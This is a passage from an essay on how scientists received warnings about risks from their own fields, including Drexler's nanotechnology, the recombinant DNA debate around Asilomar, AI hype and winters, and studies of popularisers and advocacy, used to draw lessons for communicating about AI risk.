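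Nobody is publicly known to have built a general-purpose assembler or a desktop molecular factory. Muehlhauser found in 2017 that assemblers still attracted little funding or scientific attention. The absence of a working device counts against Drexler's expectations, but less than it might seem to, because hardly anyone received money to try. Scientists' scepticism and the lack of results helped to sustain each other.

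### Separating the causes

For twenty years nearly all scientists declined to work on Drexler's assemblers, and from about 2000 some of them publicly attacked him. The doubtful chemistry is enough to explain why they declined. A young chemist in 1990 or 2005 had no experiment to start from and no obvious next step, so working on assemblers would have been a large career risk even if Drexler had never mentioned grey goo. The chemistry explains the attacks much less well, because it was just as doubtful in 1995, when Smalley gave a keynote address at Drexler's conference.

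Public alarm and the money at stake both grew between 1995 and 2003. Drexler had published the catastrophe in 1986 without provoking an attack, so a frightening popular account was not enough to provoke one by itself. Established scientists seem to have found it intolerable once they depended on public goodwill for a large programme that shared a name with what people feared. This reading is plausible, but it rests on a single case. The Initiative, Joy's essay, *Prey* and the nanotechnology bill all fall within four years, and nobody can observe what scientists would have done if the funding had arrived without the scare.

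It is also impossible to tell from this case how much of the rejection was due to the message and how much to Drexler himself, because he invented the proposal, wrote the popular book, did most of the calculations and ran the campaign, all from outside chemistry. The closest comparison is Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who led much of the Foresight Institute's technical work and fully shared Drexler's views. In 2003 Merkle was a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology and, according to Semiconductor Digest, was helping at a government-funded nanotechnology centre there. Holding Drexler's beliefs evidently did not bar everyone from a university post. Merkle's existing reputation in cryptography may have made the difference, but one career is weak evidence of that.

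Drexler's experience is therefore only a rough guide for alignment. It suggests that a field can prosper while its first populariser is shut out, and that established researchers may adopt the vocabulary but drop the original concern. That would be a worse outcome for people who care about catastrophic AI risk than the funding figures suggest, because almost all of nanotechnology's billions went to problems other than the one Drexler had raised. The cases also differ because Smalley could tell schoolchildren that the dangerous machine would never exist. Many computer scientists work on making AI systems more capable, so they cannot as easily dismiss the technology itself as a fantasy, although they can say that a catastrophe is unlikely.

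## Recombinant DNA: what happened when working biologists raised the alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with it until they knew more about the danger. Unlike Drexler, who had written about nanotechnology from outside chemistry, these biologists were warning about work in their own laboratories, and their colleagues stopped. Two years later a louder alarm reached city councils, magazines and Congress. Biologists received its spokesmen much more coldly, even though one was a Nobel laureate. Both alarms concerned the same technique and reached the same profession, so they are easier to compare than warnings in two different sciences.

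### An experiment that Paul Berg postponed

Bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy and can pass to one another. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences and leave sticky ends. A researcher can use these enzymes to cut open a plasmid, let a gene from another species stick into the gap, and put the ring back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides.

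In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, the usual bacterium for such work, which also lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape and spread cancer among people. Berg was indignant, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the Science History Institute's magazine, *Distillations*. But he consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

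Nobody knew whether the danger was real. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and that the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer simplified the technique so much that, in Berg's words, it was possible "for anybody to do anything". Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that some of them had not thought about the hazards at all.

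### Two letters and a pause

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting of specialists. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules were potentially hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a study committee and did not predict an epidemic. Edward Ziff, one of the two researchers, was just as careful in public. The Spectator (1973) reported that he was "at pains to point out" that the risks were hypothetical.

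The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, which published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually known as the Berg letter. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists to think carefully before putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but not to stop. They also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and proposed an international meeting. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

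Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they all observed the pause. Even this sober letter drew complaints about its tone. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished that the signatories had put their case "less pompously", partly because a word missing from the version in *Nature* made them seem to want to ban his long-standing research. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would disturb the public needlessly and lead to harmful restrictions on research.

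### Asilomar and the grading of experiments

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The scientists argued for three days, often about whose research would face the tightest rules. Watson wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents and that government agencies might step in. Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers wrote through the night, and the next morning nearly everyone voted for their draft. The four or five who voted against it included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the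 1974 letter. Some participants mainly wanted to keep courts and legislators out of their laboratories, so the vote is an unreliable measure of how many believed in the hazard.

The organisers published the agreement as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Most research could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. Physical containment meant equipment and rules for keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, which Berg and colleagues considered the more important safeguard, meant using bacteria and carriers that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

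| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | The same, plus restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
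| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | The same, plus gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, and, for most such work, weakened bacteria or carriers |
| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and bacteria proven unable to grow outside the laboratory |

Berg and colleagues also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They expected to revise all these judgements, and wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

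The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the draft as interim rules for federally funded research. On 23 June 1976, the NIH issued full guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and banned some experiments. Only NIH-funded scientists had to follow the guidelines, although companies generally did too.

### The public alarm of 1976 and 1977

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. According to the Distillations podcast *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a councillor had learned of the plan the day after watching *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a microbe from space that breaks out of a secure laboratory. She told the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with Harvard. Vellucci said something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such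 as a Frankenstein", and asked the scientists to guarantee there was no risk at all.

Some opponents raised more practical concerns. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, testified that people in his building did get sick and that his own laboratory poured salmonella down the drain. He also questioned who had written the NIH guidelines, comparing them to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Singer, who had helped raise the first alarm, defended the guidelines and said she was surprised to be counted among the unconcerned.

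At a second hearing on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as the activist scientists' group Science for the People reported in *Current Opinion*. It also appointed a review board of local residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Its additions included health monitoring for laboratory workers, and the city's rules also covered privately funded research. Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and in the end even he voted for the ordinance. The debate had begun with a horror film, but after a few residents spent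 several months studying the question, the city settled close to the Asilomar position.

Three eminent scientists made broader objections. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Crick, wrote in *Science* in June 1976 that nobody can call back a new form of life once it is released, and asked what right a few scientists had to interfere irreversibly with evolution. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology and had attended Asilomar, argued that evolution had kept bacterial genes apart from those of animals and plants, and that nobody could foresee the results of crossing that barrier. George Wald of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on vision, wanted scientists to lead a discussion of whether to redesign living things at all. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, he regretted that people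 turned "with relief" to the more manageable subject of safety.

The press took up the alarm with some enthusiasm. One magazine cover showed a purple mushroom cloud rising from a test tube, and a television programme called the debate the hottest scientific dispute since the splitting of the atom. But lurid coverage was not always hostile to scientists. Time's *Doomsday* made a flattering comparison between the pause and the decision of a handful of physicists in 1939 to withhold atomic data from Germany.

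Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaches of the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an eleven-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills. Berg and many colleagues lobbied hard against such proposals, and Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September 1977. None of the sixteen became law.

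### How biologists treated the critics

Hardy reports in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate*, a book review, that many of the scientists involved remembered the dispute as one of the bitterest controversies in modern science. Berg called some of the arguments against the research "facetious". When the magazine *The Sciences* published Wald's "The Case Against Genetic Engineering" in 1976, it also printed letters supporting the research from three other Nobel laureates, including Joshua Lederberg's letter to Mayor Vellucci. Printing them was a public rebuke, but it also shows that the laureates' arguments and Wald's could appear in the same magazine.

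King told Distillations that colleagues he knew well walked past him without a greeting for some years, and that he remained the "black sheep" of his department throughout his fifty years there. But he kept his professorship, and drug companies later hired him as a consultant. Sinsheimer became chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1977, and in 1985 he convened one of the first serious discussions of sequencing the human genome. Wald was already close to retirement and had won his Nobel Prize.

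So in these cases the critics lost goodwill but kept their careers. However, well-established scientists can survive a dispute that might end a young scientist's career, and scientists who kept quiet for that reason are hard to find in the records. King's account is also his own recollection, half a century later.

### The evidence that changed minds

In June 1977 about fifty scientists, including many specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether recombinant DNA could turn *E. coli* K-12 into the cause of an epidemic. K-12, the strain most researchers used, had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and did badly in the human gut. A bacterium also needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and one added gene would be unlikely to supply them. The participants concluded that the danger of creating an epidemic strain was negligible. They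 were less certain about some other possibilities, such as K-12 passing its new genes to hardier bacteria.

The Falmouth conclusion came as much from expertise as from new data. Fredrickson points out that a working group at Asilomar had already presented similar calculations, but the debate moved too quickly for people to absorb them. Few of the molecular biologists at Asilomar had much experience of epidemics. When Anderson asked the members of one working group which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. So the original alarm came from experts on genes who were judging a question about infection.

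Researchers at the NIH tested the hazard more directly in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice did not catch the virus. In related tests, purified molecules carrying two copies of the viral DNA could infect mice when injected, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. Most biologists found the results reassuring, but a few critics thought the tests had revealed a new route of infection.

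Other discoveries also made the experiments look safer. Biologists learned in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions, which cells must edit out before they can make the protein. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*. Biologists also found that species exchange DNA in nature more often than Sinsheimer had supposed. Meanwhile, researchers had bred a weakened strain of *E. coli* that sunlight, detergent or the bile in a human gut would kill, although it later proved hardier than they had believed.

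The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Harvard never used its planned laboratory for recombinant DNA, because by the time it was ready the experiments no longer needed one. Lobbying and the promise of new medicines had weakened support for legislation before the most direct evidence was published. Kennedy gave up his bill shortly after Falmouth, but the NIH researchers did not publish the mouse experiments until 1979.

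### Watson's regret and Berg's defence

Watson regretted the pause almost at once. He said he had been a "jackass" to sign the 1974 letter, and in 1977 he wrote that the affair was "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He objected partly because nobody could measure the risks and partly because of the consequences. Reports from Asilomar had brought the issue into the newspapers, so a sober warning among experts had helped set off a lurid debate.

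Berg was less sure. When a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said it had been right at the time but he did not know what he would do now. He told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He later saw it much more favourably. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. They accepted that those who had seen no risk had been right, but argued that the scientists' candour had persuaded officials to adopt guidelines that could be relaxed as evidence came in, and had helped to avoid restrictive legislation.

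Berg and Singer were defending their own decision after everything had turned out well, so their testimony needs support from other sources. In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, examined whether the case held lessons for work on AI risk, and interviewed Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore. She concluded that the feared dangers were almost non-existent, and that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, adds that the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety and plausibly averted regulation.

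The scientists who first raised the alarm suffered remarkably little for being wrong. Baltimore won a Nobel Prize in 1975, Daniel Nathans in 1978 and Berg in 1980. The prizes were for their research, so they show only that the warning had not disqualified anyone. The wording of the 1974 letter probably helped. Its signatories had asked for time to find out whether a danger existed, so finding none did not contradict what they had said. If they had predicted that recombinant DNA would cause an epidemic, they would have looked foolish by 1980.

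### Why the first alarm kept its credibility

The signatories' seniority is an obvious explanation. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky as saying that the signatories of the 1974 letter read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". The experience of Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, suggests that seniority mattered. In 1971 Lewis was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses because he thought they might be dangerous. Watson, who had not met him before, listed ways of forcing him to hand them over. Lewis supplied samples the next month, and then persuaded the NIH to make recipients sign an agreement to take precautions. According to Fredrickson, a number of recipients broke the agreement. Scientists everywhere observed the 1974 pause, even though they had signed no agreement to do so.

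But seniority cannot be the whole explanation, because Wald, Chargaff and Sinsheimer were at least as senior as most of the people who signed the Berg letter. One difference is that the signatories were doing, or about to do, the experiments they wanted to stop, whereas Wald and Chargaff were asking other people to give something up. Baltimore, for example, set aside some of his own polio research. Colleagues could hardly accuse the signatories of envy or ignorance, and the sacrifice made their concern more believable.

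It also helped that the hazard was narrow. Biologists could discuss whether a particular gene in a particular bacterium might cause disease, and design containment to prevent it. They could do much less with a claim that mixing species might have unforeseeable effects on evolution. A narrow hazard is also easier to test. The Falmouth participants and the mouse experiments could address the risk of an *E. coli* epidemic, but no experiment lasting a few years could have resolved Chargaff's concern about evolution.

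King's experience doesn't fit this explanation well. He was a molecular biologist, and his worries about sick laboratory workers and contaminated drains were narrower and easier to check than Berg's, but his colleagues still shunned him. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had a better reception. In August 1974 he sent Berg's committee a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions than the committee had requested, and he sent hundreds of copies to other biologists. Berg replied to the arguments and invited him to speak at Asilomar. Curtiss went on to lead the work on the weakened strain of *E. coli*.

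Both men wanted more caution. The clearest difference is that Curtiss addressed other scientists and proposed measures that scientists would run, while King took his case to a city council and said that the public should decide. This suggests that biologists objected more to losing control than to exaggerated risk, but two careers are too few to establish that. There were also no rules when Curtiss wrote, whereas the NIH had issued strict ones by the time King testified, so further demands may have seemed less reasonable.

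Another advantage of a remedy under the researchers' own control was that they could expect it to end. The pause lasted about seven months, and the grading system let most work resume. Joy, by contrast, asked scientists to give up whole lines of research for good. Nobody knows whether biologists would have accepted that, even from Berg. Grace doubts it, because many people at Asilomar wanted to continue their experiments and avoid regulation.

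Grace found two main differences between catastrophic AI risk and this case. The biologists feared experiments that were already possible, whereas most work on AI risk in 2015 concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. The people organising the response to AI risk were also seldom leading AI researchers. This second difference has since narrowed, as computer scientists' signatures on the 2023 extinction statement show.

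### What the narrow agenda left out

Some historians see the features that made the first alarm acceptable to biologists as its main fault. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Krimsky argued that Asilomar assessed only the hazards of experiments "that scientists were particularly interested in doing", and so did not consider commercial uses or deliberate misuse. Susan Wright went further in *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of regulation in Britain and the United States. She argued that leading scientists reduced a broad social question to a technical one about containment, which they were best placed to answer. She also argued that the guidelines were relaxed largely because the balance of political and commercial power had shifted, and that public summaries of meetings such as Falmouth conveyed more certainty than the discussions had.

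The record supports much of this. The organisers excluded genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons from the Asilomar agenda, and Berg and Singer confirm that they left ethics out deliberately. Science for the People sent the conference an open letter asking for public participation, but nobody formally discussed it. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers on the panel, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits, because that was a decision for society. Money was also involved, as Cohen and Boyer had filed for a patent on their method and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats commercialisation, along with public health, as one of the central controversies that gene cloning raised in the 1970s.

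Berg and Singer reply that there was too little time at Asilomar for ethics, and that the applications were too speculative to discuss usefully. That is a reasonable defence of a four-day meeting, but a weaker one of a policy process that lasted years. Wright's account of how the rules were relaxed is harder to assess. Commercial pressure clearly existed, and the direct experiments came late. But the absence of accidents over the following decades suggests that the relaxed rules were about right, whatever the motives for relaxing them.

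Bringing in outsiders also did less damage than many biologists had feared. The Cambridge ordinance gave companies settled rules, and King believes this is one reason the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. In June 2026 actors re-created the first hearing in the same room, and GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) said the hearing "paved the way" for that industry, though the industry's success may have led people to remember the dispute more favourably.

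### The anniversary and mirror life

Scientists, historians and policy specialists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting. Its organisers accepted part of Krimsky's criticism by choosing a much wider agenda than Berg had, including biological weapons and the use of AI in biology. Luis Campos, the historian who led the organisers, told Distillations that he saw reflections of the old controversy in the current one over AI. He admired the 1975 scientists' willingness to disagree and change their positions while the science was unsettled.

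The participants also discussed a recent warning that resembles the Berg letter. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape. They warned that it might also escape the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create one and that funders not support attempts to do so. Some of the signatories, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells, and Adamala gave up that research.

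This warning is far more alarming than the 1974 letter, since it describes a possible worldwide catastrophe for most complex life. It came with a technical report of about 300 pages, and its signatories included Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology and ecology, fields in which Asilomar had few experts. They asked for little immediate sacrifice, because they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and supported continued research on mirror-image molecules for medicine. Even so, some chemists who make those molecules worried that restrictions would spread to their work, much as Anderson had in 1974.

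The biologists warning about mirror life also lack two advantages that Berg's group had. The danger isn't immediate, and nobody can safely test it by building the organism, although researchers can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Prominent biologists still took the warning seriously enough to hold several international meetings on it in 2025. This is early evidence that scientists will engage with a remote and extreme danger when people in their own field describe it soberly and avoiding it requires them to give up little.

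## Studies of hype and of scientists who issue public warnings

Nanotechnology and recombinant DNA are only two cases, and both involved far more than a choice of words. Researchers have studied parts of the question on a larger scale, such as what happens to fields that promise too much, whether scientists who address the public do worse in their careers, and how people respond to alarming messages. Most participants in the psychology experiments on alarming messages were members of the public, and computer science professors may react differently.

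### How promises become obligations

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts about a technology, accurate or not, affect its development. Researchers who announce that they will soon cure a disease or translate any language attract grants, students and companies. Their sponsors then expect results, so the promises become requirements the researchers have to meet. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente called this a promise-requirement cycle. If results come too slowly, sponsors feel misled and may withdraw, and some of the people who joined because of the promise leave.

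Researchers who know this may still promise a great deal, because their rivals for funding do the same. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* describes a current example. Astrobiologists can fairly say that finding life beyond Earth would matter to everyone. When they add that an answer is close, they raise public expectations and make funding easier to justify.

Like a promise, a frightening forecast can attract donors and recruits, and it puts pressure on the forecaster to show that the danger is real. But people who warn of disaster are less likely to face an obvious failure than people who promise a new technology. Users can tell whether a machine translator works, whereas a catastrophe that hasn't happened may still be coming, or the warning may have prevented it. Sceptics may distrust warnings for that reason.

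### The AI winters

AI's founders made very large promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to do any human job in an organisation. Researchers needed sponsors who believed such promises, because their computers were expensive and they had little to sell. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford.

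Some sponsors lost patience. In 1966 a scientific panel gave several US agencies a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for the subject dried up. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding a new science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. In the usual account, his report ended most British support for AI, led funders elsewhere to ask harder questions, and so began the first "AI winter", from 1974 to 1980. Another winter followed in the late 1980s with the collapse of a funding boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

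In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh accepts the second winter but disputes the first. He writes that the Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research without a direct military use because its members were worried about the Pentagon's influence over universities during the Vietnam War, not because of broken promises about AI.

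The field also kept growing. Membership in the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the coldest years of the AI winter. Haigh suspects that any cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, and that the whole field is remembered as having struggled because researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Membership is an imperfect measure, since joining a society costs little and is weak evidence of grant funding. But Galanos (2023) also urges historians to stop dividing AI's past into winters and summers.

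There is therefore less evidence of an early hype backlash than AI folklore suggests, but the folklore could still have shaped researchers' attitudes. When the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge told a colleague he planned to tell the story of AI through its failed ideas, she replied that it was "going to be a bloody long book then".

Some AI researchers were attacking inflated language well before the expert systems boom. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". He was an AI researcher and admitted to the faults he mocked. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post about the article, summarises the three main faults. McDermott's best-known target was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer hopes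 a piece of code will do. A programmer who calls a routine "understand" may come to believe that it understands something, although the program would work the same if the routine had a meaningless name. Researchers also assumed that their problems would disappear if the parts of a program could communicate in ordinary English. They also wrote about the faults of a program's first version as though they had already built the second, which discouraged others from doing the work.

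McDermott wanted to keep AI credible by having the field control its own vocabulary, a form of boundary work. An AI researcher with this training has an obvious reason to be wary of warnings about superintelligence. Simon's forecast was hopeful and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a warning, but both assume that machines will match or exceed people at nearly everything. Researchers who have seen that assumption fail for decades can reject the warning whatever they think of its tone. Hobbhahn suspected this of the professors he spoke to, but older professors also differ from their students in many other ways.

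### When researchers understate what AI can do

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, often described the best systems as much weaker than they were. He thought this was often a reaction to hype.

One of his examples is a reading comprehension test. In 2017 two researchers added distracting text to the passages, which fooled the AI systems but not people. One of the best systems then available scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, roughly halving the error rate on the altered test. Yet other researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

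Part of the problem was that research on the weaknesses of language models lagged behind the latest models. Bowman sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, got 96% right. A reader of this literature would have compared the successes of the latest systems with the failures of old ones and concluded that the successes were suspect.

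Researchers also cited sound arguments in support of conclusions that did not follow from them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a link between words and the world outside language. This does not imply that the system will do badly at tasks that involve only text, such as translation, but other researchers cited it as if it did. Some also quoted scores from tests made up entirely of questions that a particular model had got wrong. That model is bound to score low on such a test, so its score shows little about its general ability. Because people disagree about some answers, one could build a test of this kind on which a careful person would score zero.

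Bowman worried mainly that understating what language models can do would damage researchers' credibility. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applicants, and a researcher worried about bias tells its managers that the model understands nothing. The managers can see that the model is useful, so they have little reason to believe the researcher's next claim, that it discriminates. Understatement also makes it harder to prepare for much more capable systems, whose effects Bowman thought could be catastrophic if nobody planned for them.

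These examples show that people made these misleading claims, but not how often or why. Bowman acknowledges that careful analysis takes time and that researchers often choose older models to reproduce earlier results. Language models have since become far more capable than any he discussed, so anyone who took BERT's failings for permanent limits was badly wrong. If many computer scientists believed in such limits around 2020, papers from their own journals and conferences gave them a reason to find catastrophic risk far-fetched.

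### Whether scientists punish colleagues who popularise

The "Sagan effect" is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who presented the television series *Cosmos*. Harvard refused him tenure, and the National Academy of Sciences rejected his nomination for membership. His biographers blame a belief among scientists that popularisers do less and worse research. Sagan published about one peer-reviewed paper a month throughout his career. The name covers two claims, that popularisers are weaker scientists and that their colleagues punish them, and either could be true without the other.

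Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, tested both claims with records from the CNRS, France's national research organisation. CNRS scientists report each year on their public talks, school visits, interviews and similar work. Jensen and colleagues combined the reports for 2004 to 2006 with publication records, and had reliable figures for 3,659 scientists outside the social sciences and particle physics. They measured academic output mainly by the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Because the h-index rises with age, they divided it by each scientist's career length in years.

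| Field | Number of scientists | Average for those who did no popularisation | Average for those who did some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 669 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Life sciences | 1,275 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Engineering, including information science | 504 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Chemistry | 848 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Earth sciences and astrophysics | 363 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The popularisers did slightly better in every field, although the gaps in engineering and chemistry were small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence against the belief that popularisers are weak scientists, but it doesn't show that talking to the public improves research. Senior scientists popularised more than junior ones. Among scientists of the same rank, age and discipline, the h-index made no clear difference to whether someone popularised at all. Jensen and colleagues think that journalists and institutions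 seek out successful scientists, and that some people are more active in everything.

They then tested whether scientists were punished for popularisation by looking at who was promoted to senior posts. Publication record and age mattered most. Once they had allowed for these, popularisation had a weak effect, usually positive and seldom distinguishable from zero. Speaking to the public evidently did not hurt the average CNRS scientist's chances of promotion.

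The CNRS figures count as popularisation both a school visit and a warning that one's own field may kill everybody, though the two are very different. CNRS researchers also generally hold permanent posts, so the study could not include people rejected for such posts because a hiring committee disliked their public profile. A young alignment researcher would be most vulnerable at the hiring stage.

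Scientists' own accounts are less reassuring. Ecklund, James and Lincoln (2012), in *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, interviewed researchers who felt that universities gave them little credit for outreach, especially in tenure decisions. *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*, by AbiGhannam and Dudo, describes how the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde published 13 academic papers and 29 popular articles in a year. In her annual review, her publishing rate was called "stellar" but unbalanced. She then asked other neuroscientists who did prominent public work how it had affected their careers. Most reported no overall effect, but a few said they had been refused grants or tenure.

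Martinez-Conde and Macknik conclude in *Scientists Should Speak Out More* that the Sagan effect is still a problem. Many of their interviewees suspected jealousy was the cause. The primatologist Frans de Waal told them that he usually heard about colleagues' complaints through friends. These accounts are compatible with the French figures, because the average effect can be near zero even if a few people suffer badly. But the people who felt wronged could only guess why a committee had turned them down.

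Some popularisers also take precautions. AbiGhannam and Dudo interviewed 13 winners and finalists of an American prize for early-career scientists who work with the public. They found that these scientists published more research than they needed to and were selective about which colleagues they told of their public work. Jensen and colleagues allowed for publication record, so extra papers should not have hidden a penalty from them, but having to write those papers is still a burden.

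The sociologist Simone Rödder found that scientists' approval of a colleague's fame depends on three conditions: the colleague should have credible research, hold a prominent position, and wait for journalists to call. Yoshua Bengio easily meets the first two, while Yudkowsky, who works outside universities and campaigns for attention, meets none of them in most professors' eyes. If Rödder is right, academics would react differently to the same warning depending on which of the two men gave it. The third condition is hard to meet for anyone who thinks humanity is in danger, because they are unlikely to wait for journalists before speaking out.

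### Advocacy and the credibility of climate scientists

Experiments can separate the content of a message from the reputation of the person who delivers it. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography of Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six versions of the post, ranging from a report of a scientific finding to a call for more nuclear power stations, and then asked how credible Wilson was. A member of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

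According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, all the posts except the call for nuclear power, five of the six, harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of his colleagues. Participants apparently accepted advocacy in general but found Wilson less credible when he made one particular recommendation. A demand to stop training powerful AI systems might be more like the nuclear post than the other five, because it asks for something specific that many people oppose.

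The study is a limited guide to real careers because participants read one post by a stranger, whereas a well-known campaigner repeats a message for years. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light". *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier researchers either asked very general questions or used invented posts, and paid little attention to places where scientists and the public talk to each other.

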